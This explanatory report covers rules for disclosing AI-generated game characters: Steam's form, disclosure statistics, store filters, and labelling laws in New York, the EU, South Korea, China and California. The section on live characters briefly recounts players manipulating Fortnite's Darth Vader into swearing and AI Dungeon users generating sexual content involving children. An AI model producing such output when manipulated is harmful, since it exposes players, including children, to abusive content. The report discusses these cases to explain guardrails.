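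On 16 January 2026, Simon Carless of GameDiscoverCo, which follows the Steam market, shared a screenshot of Valve's rewritten disclosure form. Valve now asked developers to declare pre-generated content only if it appeared in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". Valve wrote in the form that efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools were not the focus. Its public documentation still had the older wording in March, so a developer who read only that page might have declared more than necessary.

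The rewrite changes little for AI-generated characters, because players hear and see them. Developers must declare a generated voice even for a minor character with two lines, but not placeholder dialogue that actors replace before release. The union contract also has an exception for placeholders, so a studio working on a sequel could test scenes with a replica of a returning actor without asking the actor or telling players.

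Character speeches that a language model drafts and a writer rewrites are harder to classify. A person chose the final words, but the form still covers content "created with the help of AI tools", so it is safer for developers to declare the drafts.

Some studios have labelled games long after releasing them. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to find when each label first appeared. Among AI games with significant revenue, 22% added the label after release. *Crime Scene Cleaner* added its label 20 months after release. Many of these late labels date from around the January 2026 rewrite, which fragwyz takes as a sign that studios were hurrying to comply. That is plausible but a little odd, since the rewrite narrowed the duty. The publicity may have reminded studios that the duty existed.

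### How much developers declare

The 49.9% figure for October 2026 comes from a Reddit user who counted the AI flags in Steam's data. 松本 (2026), in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, an article on a Japanese trade site, gives yearly shares from the same count. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* reports totals as of 1 December 2026 from SteamDB, an independent database of Steam. GaugeDB, a similar database, publishes a running count in *Steam games with AI disclosures*. The outlier is *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, an academic study by Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) of Northeastern University.

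| Count | 2024 releases | 2025 releases | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user, reported by 松本 | 13.2% | 24.0% | 40.1% |
| SteamDB, reported by GamesRadar+ | 12.0% | 22.1% | 41.7% |
| GaugeDB | 11.2% | 20.1% | 41.0% |
| Bazzaz and Cooper | 5.6% | 10.3% | not covered |

The academic figure for 2025 is too low because it is based on an incomplete list. SteamDB doesn't allow automated copying, so Bazzaz and Cooper collected its list of AI-labelled games by hand and ended up with 5,970. They write in their introduction that more than 10,000 games were labelled by February 2026, and *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) gives 10,258 for November 2025. Bazzaz and Cooper count just over 3,000 labelled games for 2024 and 2025 together, while SteamDB now lists 6,892 for those years. Because they counted only about half of the labelled games, the share they calculated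 is also about half of what it should be.

Late labelling probably also explains some of the gap, since a count of 2025's games made today includes labels added after their release.

The figure of about 20% comes from the analytics company Totally Human. In July 2025 it found that nearly 8,000 games on Steam, 7% of the catalogue, disclosed generative AI use, as did 20% of that year's releases, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025). The outlet later described the 8,000 as games released in the first half of 2025, which cannot be right because SteamDB lists only 4,677 games with the disclosure for the whole year.

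The small differences between the other three counts matter less. GaugeDB, for example, leaves out 9,368 games whose store pages it cannot read, many of them adult-only titles that require signing in.

The share of labelled games has also grown faster than at least one forecast predicted. In mid-2026 fragwyz extrapolated the trend and expected labelled games to pass half of all releases in 2027 or 2028. In October 2026 they already made up 49.9% of releases, although fragwyz's method may give lower figures because it separates labels present at submission from those added later.

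These counts give a hobby project the same weight as a blockbuster. Among games released in 2026, 47% of those with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI, against 14% of those with at least 1,000, according to 松本. Most new releases on Steam attract almost no players. GamesRadar+ cites an analysis of 11,127 games, demos and add-ons released in one month, 83% of which never had more than ten people playing at once. Some popular games disclose AI use, including *ARC Raiders*, *Crimson Desert* and *NBA 2K27*, but the half of new releases that disclose it make up far less than half of what people play.

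A disclosure doesn't usually mean that a game has an AI-generated voice. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a site run by Totally Human, sorts the statements by what developers used AI for, and a game can fall into several categories.

| Use that the developer names | Released games | Share of released games with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional images | 12,043 | 65.6% |
| Marketing material | 5,303 | 28.9% |
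| Writing, including dialogue | 2,497 | 13.6% |
| Voice-over | 1,774 | 9.7% |
| No particular use | 1,150 | 6.3% |
| Generation during play | 410 | 2.2% |
| Animation | 398 | 2.2% |

The Reddit user estimated that 7% of games disclosing AI use had generated voices. If the share among October's labelled games was between 7% and 10%, games with generated voices would make up between 3.5% and 5% of that month's releases. This range is a better guide than the 49.9% headline figure to how many games have AI-generated speaking characters, but it leaves out silent ones. An unknown share of the image category is character portraits and sprites, which would also count as AI-generated characters.

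Characters generated during play are still rare, but more are coming. "We Love It" lists 464 unreleased games whose developers disclose AI generation during play, more than the number of released games that do.

### What the statements tell a player

Valve's data show that a developer used AI, but the details of how are only in the developer's statement. Zhang studied 584 statements from games released in 2024, about a quarter of the labelled games that SteamDB now lists for that year. Zhang used BERTopic software to group the statements by similar wording, then read selected ones closely. According to Bazzaz and Cooper's summary of the study, developers most often disclosed using AI for voice generation, visual assets, translation and help with their workflow.

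Voice ranks higher there than in We Love It's table, where fewer than one in ten disclosing games mention it. One reason may be that this kind of software finds recurring themes in the wording, and a theme can be distinct without being frequent. Developers of better-funded games may also write more about voices. fragwyz compared 138 labelled games that had at least 1,000 reviews with 400 randomly chosen labelled games that had fewer than 50. Of the successful games, 24% mentioned AI voices, against 8% of the others.

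Zhang's main finding was that developers' disclosures ranged from a single vague phrase to a detailed, reflective explanation, because Valve enforces no standard for scope, format or precision. Zhang warned of "ethics bluewashing", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for adopting ethical rules mainly to look responsible.

In a text analysis by fragwyz, the median disclosure statement had 13 words for unsuccessful games and 22 for successful ones. Among developers of unsuccessful games, 35% wrote a single line of ten words or fewer. However, 59% of developers of successful games used words that make the role of AI sound small, such as "assist" or "supplementary", compared with 41% of developers of unsuccessful games. Longer statements are therefore not always franker, and some only contain an admission that AI "may have been used".

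The Steam disclosure for Crystal Dynamics' remake of the first *Tomb Raider* says that AI-assisted tools supported "some early exploration" and temporary material during development. Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026) reports the angry reaction and says that the disclosure makes no sense to its writer. The confusion is understandable because Steam's rewritten form doesn't require studios to declare temporary material that players never encounter, so a player who sees such a declaration may well suspect that some of the material stayed in the game.

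Bazzaz and Cooper propose that stores require developers to specify which assets AI generated, how people changed them afterwards and why the studio used AI. The first two requirements seem practical. The third seems less useful because studios will nearly always have used AI to save money or time, and most would describe that reason in euphemisms.

### A poor and a good statement for *Harbour Nine*

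A weak statement for *Harbour Nine* could read like many real ones:

> AI tools assisted us with some of the voices and other content in this game.

The statement is true, but a player cannot tell from it that one main character speaks entirely in a copied voice, that the presenter's face is generated, or that the shopkeeper's replies are generated during play. "Assisted" also understates the role of software that voices all 2,400 of the captain's lines.

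A better version answers Valve's two questions separately:

> Our writers wrote the captain's 2,400 lines, and AI software speaks them in a copy of an actor's voice. He agreed to this and we paid him. AI software also made the presenter's face and voice, which do not portray a real person. The presenter appears in our advertisements too. Human actors recorded all the other parts except the shopkeeper. AI software writes the shopkeeper's replies to you while you play and speaks them in a copy of another actor's voice, with her consent. Nobody checks these replies before you hear them. You can turn them off in the settings.

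This is several times longer than the typical statement but can still be read in half a minute. Valve doesn't ask for the sentences about consent, but they are worth including because a player who learns that a game copied an actor's voice will want to know whether the actor agreed. The studio should not name the actors unless they have agreed to that too.

Precise statements are easier to get wrong. The sentence about human actors would become false if the synthetic French chapter were added, and the one about the settings is useful only if the switch exists. Players do check these statements, and Bazzaz and Cooper quote a reviewer who accused a developer of dishonesty for declaring only audio when other parts of the game also looked generated. A studio can guard against errors by having the person who keeps the performers' consent forms approve the statement before each update.

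### itch.io and other stores

The store itch.io, where many small independent developers sell their work, has gone further than Steam by letting visitors remove titles with an AI declaration from their search results. It introduced this filter on 3 November 2026, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Itch.io adds a filter for games with gen AI disclosures*.

Until then itch.io had required a declaration for game assets, the ready-made art, sounds and models that developers buy to build games. It now also requires one for tabletop games, books, comics and soundtracks, according to *itch.io führt KI-Filter ein* (Parzl, 2026). Video games are not on that list, so the *Harbour Nine* studio could apparently leave the question unanswered on itch.io.

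Itch.io was reacting to a flood of uploads. 松本 reports that the number of game pages created each day rose from about 3,000 in early August to about 6,000 at the end of October, while downloads and purchases did not double. When asked why, the store's official account invited people to guess. The store also removed terabytes of AI-generated spam (Girdwood, 2026, *Itch.io deletes terabytes of AI spam and enforces TTRPG disclosures*). Its quality guidelines had already allowed this for more than two years under a clause on AI spam (McFerran, 2026, *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*). Some users want a complete ban on generative AI (Kerr, 2026, *itch.io expands generative AI filtering as some users call for widespread ban*).

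Declaring AI use drives away far more shoppers when a store lets them filter by it. On Steam, a shopper who dislikes AI has to open a game's page and find the statement, while on itch.io the same shopper can hide every declared title. Developers who don't declare keep those visitors, so a store with a filter needs to firmly require declarations and do some checking. If declaring is voluntary, the filter mostly penalises honest developers.

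Steam has no such filter, although players asked for one again during its October 2026 festival of upcoming games. That month, a member of Valve's Steam business team told developers in South Korea that the company was looking for solutions to the low-quality games, but preferred improving the shopping experience to restricting who can publish. A programmer who goes by seeeeew has released a browser extension that makes the disclosures easier to spot.

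Players on other stores may see no AI disclosure. Brandon Sheffield, who directs the studio Necrosoft Games, wishes "all platforms" would copy Steam's rule, which implies that some have not. The *Harbour Nine* studio should read the current submission rules of each console, phone and PC store. It could also put the full statement on its website and in the game's credits, where players from any store can find it.

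### The argument over labels

The loudest critic of Steam's rule is Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a rival PC store. In June 2026 he called the label a "Scarlet Letter", or badge of shame, and complained that it made it much harder for a developer to succeed, as Koselke (2026) reported in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*. In October he objected to forcing developers to write a "political statement" for a "hate mob" to use against them, according to the headline of GamesRadar+'s *Still mad at Valve for Steam's AI disclosures*. He asked whether Valve should also make developers list their politics if many players disliked Democrats or Republicans, as 薯泥 (2026) reported in *Epic執行長批Steam強制揭露AI影響開發者生計 Valve多年來阻礙遊戲業發展*. By November he was complaining that the label associates AI with bad games, which is unfair to developers who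 make good ones, according to GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games' Tim Sweeney says Steam's AI disclosure is "unfair to developers"*.

Epic has a commercial interest in this question, though Sweeney could still be right. The company competes with Steam, is reorganising its development around AI, and supplies the tool for adding AI characters to *Fortnite*.

His comparison with party politics is weak, because a generated voice is part of what the player buys and a developer's vote is not. It works better against some of the rule's defenders. Brian "Burgee", who makes the game *Erenshor*, told GamesRadar+ in *Steam's required AI disclosure is the right move* that players have a right to know how developers make their games and to choose what they support. Boycotting a good game because of how its studio made it is something like a political choice, and the label helps players make it. Shops accept such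 choices about other goods, like eggs and clothes, so this is hardly a reason to hide the information.

Sweeney has also argued that labels are pointless because AI will soon be part of nearly all game production. The January 2026 rewrite partly addresses this objection, since developers no longer have to declare tools whose output players never see or hear. The October figure supports his case, however, because shoppers learn very little from a yes-or-no label on half of all new games. As that share grows, the written statement becomes the only useful part of the disclosure.

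David Goldfarb, who worked on the *Battlefield* series and founded the studio The Outsiders, gave Sweeney a balanced reply. He wrote that customers have a right to know what they are buying, and that plenty of them bought *ARC Raiders* anyway. He thought the "jury's out" on whether the rule hurts small teams that need AI to survive. That is the part of Sweeney's complaint that deserves testing, since a large publisher can survive bad publicity much more easily than a two-person team that can't afford an artist.

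Other developers are less worried. Sheffield was glad of the rule, though he said many developers ignore it. Helen Carmichael of Grey Alien Games, which makes card games, also welcomed the transparency.

In March 2026 the website GamesIndustry.biz surveyed 826 people who work in games, and 88.4% thought Valve should force developers to declare generative AI, according to PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think*. Valve now requires developers to declare only AI content that players consume. Asked about that limit, 48.7% disagreed with it and 32.1% agreed. Most (76.8%) said they would declare AI on their own game's page even if they had used it only for concept work or efficiency.

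Most of the respondents would not have to disclose any AI use of their own, since 78.1% never used AI themselves. Only 2.3% used it to generate voices, and 66.1% said that their studio didn't use it. By contrast, 52% of developers in the 2025 survey by the Game Developers Conference, a large annual industry event, worked at companies that used AI, according to Video Games Chronicle. Nearly two thirds of the GamesIndustry.biz sample also came from studios with fewer than 50 people. The survey is good evidence that developers who avoid AI want others to disclose it, but weaker evidence of what developers who use AI want. One respondent predicted that soon "players will no longer care and then we won't disclose it anymore".

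The answers about format are probably more useful to Valve, because they depend less on whether a respondent uses AI. Just over half (51.9%) preferred a checklist that shows players how the developer used AI, 28.4% thought a yes or no was enough, and 13.7% wanted a full written account. A checklist would prevent statements as empty as the poor example for *Harbour Nine*, and it would let a store filter for generated voices without hiding every game that has one AI-made painting. If it included a box for "copies a real person's voice", Valve would know to ask any developer who ticked it for the signed consent.

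## Where the law requires AI-generated characters to be labelled

Steam's rule applies when AI made something that players will see or hear. Most legislatures have chosen different conditions. New York's law applies when an invented human appears in an advertisement, while the European Union's applies to conversations, generated files and realistic fakes. The same character can therefore need a label in one place but not in another.

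### New York: an invented human in an advertisement

Section 396-b of New York's General Business Law dates from 1965, when it dealt with traders who gave newspapers and broadcasters false details about themselves. The New York State Senate passed an amendment adding synthetic performers, defined as figures that a computer "created, reproduced, or modified" to look like a human performing on screen and that are not recognisable as any real performer.

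The word "modified" in New York's labelling law could surprise advertisers. If a company films a model and alters her face until nobody could recognise her, it seems to have made a synthetic performer. Under the actors' contract, the same alteration appears to take a character out of the replica terms. A studio that alters an actor's likeness to avoid those terms could therefore need a New York label when the character advertises another product.

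The duty applies to a business that produces or creates an advertisement for the property or services it deals in. This clearly covers a headphone maker that produces its own advertisements. It is less clear whether it covers an agency that makes them for a client, because the agency sells advertising, not headphones. The business must also have actual knowledge that a synthetic performer appears. A company that buys a finished advertisement and never asks how the agency made it may have no duty to label it, which gives companies a reason not to ask. A careful company would have the agency state in writing whether any performer is synthetic.

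Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) calls the New York statute the first American state law aimed at digitally created human performers in commercial advertising. The firm notes that the duty to label depends on the performer's presence, so an advertisement needs a label even if it misleads no one. The label must be conspicuous, but the statute prescribes no wording, size or duration.

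The bill's sponsors argued that unlabelled synthetic performers contribute to "a false news narrative", in a justification quoted by Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp. However, the law covers only advertising, so it does not apply to a synthetic newsreader.

Besides the media that carry advertisements, the law exempts:

- audio advertisements
- advertisements in which AI does nothing except translate a human performer's words into another language
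- advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and similar works, if they use the synthetic performer consistently with its use in the work

### The presenter in a trailer and in a headphone advertisement

A trailer for *Harbour Nine* in which the presenter introduces the docks, as in the game, needs no label in New York. The exemption would probably not cover a trailer in which the presenter poses as a delighted customer who has played for 40 hours, because that is not the presenter's role in the game.

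The headphone company's advertisement needs a label in any case, provided the company knows that the presenter is synthetic. The studio should state in the licence that the presenter is synthetic, which establishes that the company knew and protects the studio if the company later claims otherwise. New York requires no label if the company uses only the presenter's voice in a radio spot.

### The EU's three duties

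The European Union's AI Act reaches the game itself as well as its advertising. Article 50 contains three duties that matter for characters:

1. People must know when they are interacting with an AI system.
2. Generated sound, images, video and text must carry a mark that software can detect.
3. Deepfakes must carry a label that people can see or hear.

The first two duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The third falls on the deployer, a company or person using an AI system professionally. The *Harbour Nine* studio is probably the provider of the shopkeeper, because it sells the talking character under its own name, even if another company's language model writes the replies. The studio is a deployer when it voices the captain with a voice generator it has bought.

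The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest account of how these duties apply to games. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. A studio outside the EU must also comply if it directs its game to people in the EU, for example by selling it there on Steam. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label deepfakes. A fan who gives away a mod with a cloned voice would probably be exempt for this reason, but the company that supplied the cloning tool must still mark the output.

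### Telling players that they are talking to an AI

A provider need not tell users that they are dealing with an AI if this is obvious. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly and wants "almost no doubt left" in the mind of an average member of the likely audience. Its examples include AI characters in a single-player game, provided that the nature of the game makes clear that no other person can take part and that all users, including vulnerable ones, can easily tell they are conversing with an AI.

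The shopkeeper meets the first condition if *Harbour Nine* is strictly single-player. The second is harder to meet, because a game for all ages will have young children in its audience, and a young child may well believe that a person is answering. If the studio added an online mode, the shopkeeper would almost certainly need a notice, since players could reasonably take a human-sounding character for another player. A notice is so easy to add that it makes little sense to rely on the exception.

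For most systems, one prominent notice before the first exchange is enough. A notice that appears only in the terms of use or documentation does not count, and neither does a general line such as "Services on this website use AI". The statement on the Steam page would therefore not be enough by itself, but a caption reading "You are talking to an AI" when the player first enters the shop should be. Where children are likely to play, the wording has to be simple enough for them to understand.

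The European Commission also expects an AI system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. A shopkeeper in a game would break character by saying so herself. When a player asks whether she is real, the studio could have the game show the caption again and let her answer in role.

### Marks that software can read

The second duty applies to providers, who must build a machine-readable mark into their systems' output, such as a watermark in the sound or signed data attached to the file, and give people a way to check for it. Players will never notice the mark. If the studio buys a voice generator, the generator's provider must mark the captain's lines. If the studio trains its own voice model, it becomes a provider as well as a deployer and must mark the lines itself.

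A studio has to mark only the final output, not every test version. The European Commission excludes output that stays inside a production workflow, and gives games as an example. It also excludes source code and very short items, such as single words and interface labels.

Live speech may qualify for another exemption, which covers content that a player consumes immediately and nobody records, stores or passes on. The provider has to show that marking is not technically feasible and must make players aware that AI generates the content, for instance with a notice at the start of a session. A studio that considers its single-player shopkeeper too obviously an AI to need a notice under the first duty would still need one to use this exemption for the character's speech. The condition about recording is hard to apply to games, because players often record and stream them. The studio can argue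 that it does not do the recording, but nobody has tested that argument.

Marking written dialogue may not be feasible. The EU's voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, published in June 2026, treats text of fewer than 200 tokens as very short and often impossible to watermark reliably. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words, which is more than most game characters say at once.

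### The deepfake label

The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as a picture, audio recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that people are likely to mistake for something authentic or truthful. On an ordinary reading, an invented presenter is not a deepfake, because no such person exists. The European Commission reads the definition more widely to include anyone who "can plausibly exist", so a realistic invented human can be a deepfake but a dragon cannot.

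This reading is open to challenge because it comes close to deleting the word "existing" from the definition. In its favour, the article is meant to reduce deception, and an invented doctor who recommends a pill can deceive a viewer as thoroughly as a copy of a real one. The Court of Justice may eventually have to choose between the wording and the purpose. Until it does, a studio that leaves a realistic presenter unlabelled because the person is invented takes a risk by going against the regulators' published view.

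Realism alone does not make a deepfake, since the audience must also be likely to take the content for authentic. The European Commission applies this test to several cases close to games:

- Invented forests and castles in a video game are not deepfakes.
- A replicated voice for a fictional character in a game, audiobook or animation is not a deepfake if nobody is deceived about the narrator's identity.
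- Game images that simulate real people can be deepfakes, but need only a lighter form of label.
- A video of a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product, and doing nothing else, needs the full label.

The captain falls under the example about voices, so his lines probably need no deepfake label, but the condition about deception matters. If the credits simply list the actor as the captain, players will think he performed the part. The European Commission elsewhere lists digital replicas of actors and simulated performances among the things that can make a film falsely appear authentic. A credit such as "Voice generated by AI from recordings of the actor, with his consent" would remove most of the doubt.

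The lighter label is for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The maker must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This rule applies to the presenter in *Harbour Nine* if the presenter counts as a deepfake at all. It would probably cover the trailer too, because the European Commission applies it to film trailers. New York would not require a label on that trailer, so a studio planning one worldwide campaign should start from the European rule.

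The code of practice has its own provisions for creative works, and the European Commission supplies an optional icon in three variants that any deployer can use. A label must show the letters "AI" and must reach the audience no later than the first exposure, without any effort on their part. The code mentions closing credits as a possible place, which is hard to square with the rule about first exposure, since a player reaches the credits after many hours with the character. An opening screen is safer:

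> AI generated the presenter in this game. The presenter is not a real person.

This leniency does not apply to the headphone advertisement. For video, the code requires the label at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. For audio alone, it requires a short spoken disclaimer at the start or another audible signal that the company has explained to the public. The radio spot that New York exempts could need a spoken label in Europe if listeners would take the voice for a real person's. In user tests of the EU's icon designs, people understood versions with a word such as "modified" better than versions without one.

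If the company that commissions the advertisement leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer and carries the duty to label. A headphone company that asks for the presenter by name has made that decision itself, and would probably have to make sure the advertisement is labelled.

### Which parts of Article 50 apply in December 2026

All three duties now apply. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July (Cooley, 2026), gave some providers four more months. The extension covered only the machine-readable marks required of generative systems already on the market before 2 August (Council of the European Union, 2026). Those systems have had to comply since 2 December (McCann FitzGerald, *AI Transparency*, 2026). The duty to tell people they are talking with an AI was not delayed,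 even for characters released years earlier.

The rules are more lenient for old content than for old systems. Nobody has to label or mark output that AI generated before 2 August 2026. If the studio had generated all the captain's lines in June, they would stay exempt, but 50 new lines in a December update would not. Keeping the generation date with each audio file helps show which lines are exempt.

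Companies can sign the code of practice to help demonstrate compliance, and regulators will then mostly check whether they follow it. However, the Council of the European Union notes that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies.

### South Korea: what the service provides to its users

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Under Article 31, a business that offers a product or service based on generative AI must tell users this in advance and label the output as AI-generated. If the output is sound, images or video that people could hardly tell from reality, the business must disclose that it is AI-generated in a way that users clearly recognise. For artistic or creative works, it may disclose this in a way that does not interfere with enjoying the work, much as in the EU.

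The duty falls on businesses that supply AI to users, not on people who only use an AI tool to make something. Guidance from the Ministry of Science and ICT treats a film producer who uses a purchased AI generator as a user. By the same logic, the *Harbour Nine* studio would not have to label the captain if it made his lines with another company's tool, but it would have to label the shopkeeper, because in that case the game itself delivers AI output to players.

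Under the guidance, when output stays inside a service such as a game or a chatbot, the business can use the interface to disclose that it is AI-generated, for example with a notice at login or a mark on the character. Output that users can take out of the service needs a label that stays with it, so a studio that lets players export clips of the shopkeeper should put the label in the clips. For output that nobody would mistake for reality, such as animation, a mark that only software can read may be enough.

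### China: visible labels and hidden ones

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label. One is visible or audible and applies to services that could confuse the public, including simulated human conversation, synthetic voices, generated faces and realistic virtual scenes. The other is hidden data in the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that made it.

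The measures have no separate rule for games. The closest is the rule for virtual scenes, which requires a prominent notice on the opening screen and allows further notices while the scene continues. A studio could satisfy it with the same kind of opening screen it uses to comply with EU rules. Before listing an app, app stores must by law ask whether it offers AI generation and, if so, check its labelling. Valve's developer survey, by contrast, is required only by its own store policy.

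The rules are clearest for the shopkeeper, whose speech an AI system generates for the public during play. They are less clear for the captain, whose lines the studio generated privately and shipped as ordinary audio files. Labelling both on the opening screen takes no extra work.

### California: the large generators

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies that make generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The law does not cover text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

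The act exempts products that provide exclusively "non-user-generated" video games, television, films or interactive experiences. *Harbour Nine* fits that wording, and few studios would reach a million monthly users anyway. A platform where players make their own games and characters has a weaker claim to the exemption, because that content is user-generated. The act may still affect the captain indirectly. If the studio made his lines with a large commercial generator, they should already contain the hidden disclosure, but Californian players will not see a label as a result.

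### Comparing the triggers

The table shows how each law would treat a realistic invented human, a copy of a real person and a cartoon animal.

| Law | Trigger | Invented human | Copy of a real person | Cartoon animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, § 396-b | Invented human in an advertisement | Label | No label if people can recognise the person | Escapes |
| EU, notice | Interaction with an AI | Notice if it converses, unless obvious | Same | Same, though it may be more obvious |
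| EU, marking | Any generated sound, image, video or text | Hidden mark | Hidden mark | Hidden mark |
| EU, deepfake label | Realistic content that appears authentic | Label, on the Commission's reading; lighter in fiction | Label; lighter in fiction | Escapes |
| South Korea | Generative AI output that a business supplies to users | Clear label; flexible in games and art | Same | A hidden mark may be enough |
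| China | AI-generated content, with visible labels where it could confuse the public | Visible and hidden labels | Visible and hidden labels | Hidden label; a visible one is less likely unless it talks |
| California | Image, video or audio from a very large generator | Hidden disclosure from the generator's maker | Same | Same |

A cartoon character does not need the New York label or the EU's deepfake label, the two that an audience would notice in an advertisement. The European Commission gives the example of AI-generated mice arguing about cheese in a cheese manufacturer's advertisement. They need no deepfake label because nobody would take them for real. If one of those mice answered customers' questions on the manufacturer's website, the company would have to tell customers that they were talking to an AI, unless that was obvious.

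It is harder to tell whether drawn humans need a label. A flat cartoon sailor gives no impression of a human performer, but game characters range from obvious drawings to faces that pass for photographs, and neither New York nor the EU sets a point at which the label becomes necessary. A studio can show a few people a short clip without explanation and ask whether they think they are watching a real person. If some do, it should label the character.

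If a studio gave a cartoon gull the cloned voice of a well-known actor, New York would require no label, because the gull does not look human. Under the EU example about fictional characters' voices, the gull would probably not need a deepfake label either, unless the studio misled people about who was speaking. Audiences could therefore hear the cloned voice without seeing any notice, and only the consent rules would protect the actor.

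## Rules for characters that talk with players in real time

Nobody can check the shopkeeper's lines in *Harbour Nine* before a player hears them. Stores and legislatures therefore regulate the limits a studio places on such characters and, increasingly, the age of the people who may talk to them.

### How a live character produces a line

Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes a tool that *Fortnite* creators can use to make characters that talk with players. The creator writes a prompt that sets out who the character is, what it knows and how it behaves, and then picks a voice. When a player speaks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite processes the audio and writes a reply, which ElevenLabs' software turns into speech. Epic adds safety layers to keep replies within its rules. The game can rewrite the prompt during play, for instance to add the player's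 statistics, and a reply can trigger events. In Epic's example, a player opens the city gates by persuading a character that they are worthy.

When a player asks a shopkeeper character for rope, the game could send the question to a language model along with the character's instructions and price list. A filter would check the reply, and a voice model would speak it in the actor's voice. Because the player is waiting, no person has time to check the reply, so the actor can consent only to a kind of conversation rather than to each line.

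Testing helps, but it cannot replace approval of each line. Suppose the studio reads 10,000 test replies and finds nothing wrong. It can then be 95% confident that no more than about three replies in 10,000 are bad, by a statistical rule of thumb called the "rule of three". If players hear two million of her lines, as in the earlier pay example, up to 600 of them could still be bad. The true number may be higher, because the rule assumes that players behave like the testers, and some players will deliberately try to make her swear.

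### What players did with Darth Vader and *AI Dungeon*

After players got *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader to swear, Epic said it had patched the game within 30 minutes. The quick fix mattered more here than the quality of the original filter. Studios can prepare to respond this quickly by building a switch that replaces live replies with recorded ones without a new release.

In *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure released in 2019, a language model writes the story as the player types, and players know from the title that they are dealing with an AI. In 2021 OpenAI, which supplied the model, found that some players were generating sexual scenes involving children. The developer, Latitude, added a filter, but players complained that it also blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". They were angrier to learn that staff might read private stories the filter had flagged, which Latitude had not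 made clear. A studio that plans to read flagged conversations with an AI character should tell players so on the same screen that tells them the character is an AI.

### Steam's extra demands

Steam's survey asks for a description of the "guardrails" that keep a live character from generating illegal content, but Valve sets no standard for them. A shopkeeper who swears would not break this requirement, although she might break the limits described in her actor's consent form. A useful answer for *Harbour Nine* would cover both:

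> The shopkeeper answers questions about her stock, the town and the player's errands. A filter checks what the player says and what the shopkeeper is about to reply. If either fails the check, the game plays a recorded refusal. She remembers nothing after the player quits. Players can report a reply from the pause menu, and we can switch every copy of the game to recorded lines from our server.

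Valve refuses to sell games that generate adult-only sexual content live, whatever guardrails they have, though it accepts such content if the developer made it before release. Valve says live generation could interfere with its efforts to enforce legal limits, respect developers' freedom and meet customers' expectations. The distinction makes sense for a store that checks games before release, because reviewers can't check images a model hasn't generated yet. Valve says the ban applies "at this time", so it may change.

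Valve tells developers how they may charge for live AI, since an outside service costs money for every exchange. They can include the cost in the price of the game, or sell access through small payments, a subscription or a one-off add-on. Charging by the exchange gives a studio a reason to make the character hard to leave, because it earns more when players talk for longer. Including the cost in the game's price avoids that incentive, but the studio then keeps paying for players' conversations for as long as the character stays online.

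### Rules for *Fortnite* creators

Epic had announced that it would share what it learned from Vader with people who build their own games, or "islands", inside *Fortnite*, through a tool called the Persona Device (Epic Games, 2025). When the tool came out for testing in April 2026, creators could not yet publish islands that used it. Epic wrote the rules before allowing publication, which it planned to do after a later test version.

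Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) forbid creators to design AI characters that give medical or mental health guidance, or that play a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion. Creators also must not try to get around Epic's safety systems. Penalties go up to an account ban. These rules are stricter than Steam's in one respect, because Steam has no general ban on live characters that flirt.

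The ordinary content rules apply to AI characters too, and some are hard to follow when nobody writes the lines in advance. *Fortnite* islands may not refer to alcohol in any form, so if someone rebuilt the *Harbour Nine* shopkeeper there, she could not offer a player rum. A creator who uses a live character has to put the ban in the prompt and rely on the model and Epic's filters to enforce it. Under the rules, creators are responsible for their islands, with no promise of leniency if a careful prompt fails.

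Creators may not impersonate celebrities, government officials, other players "or anyone else". They choose a voice in Epic's tool, so Epic and its supplier are mainly responsible for getting the speaker's consent. To get an age rating, creators must declare violence, gambling themes, purchases and several other things, but not the use of AI. European law would still require that players be told a character is an AI, unless that was obvious.

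### When a character counts as a companion

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for company, often one that plays a friend or partner. California, New York and China have passed rules for these programs since 2025. Legislators mainly had companion apps in mind, but each law defines these programs by what the software does, so a game character can meet the definition.

| Law | Which software it covers | Treatment of games | In force |
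|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions | Exempt if the character keeps to the game | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, 2025 law | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | No exemption | 5 November 2025 |
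| New York, 2026 law | Generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" | No exemption | 1 January 2027 |
| China, 2026 measures | Simulates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating for "ongoing emotional interaction" | No exemption | 15 July 2026 |

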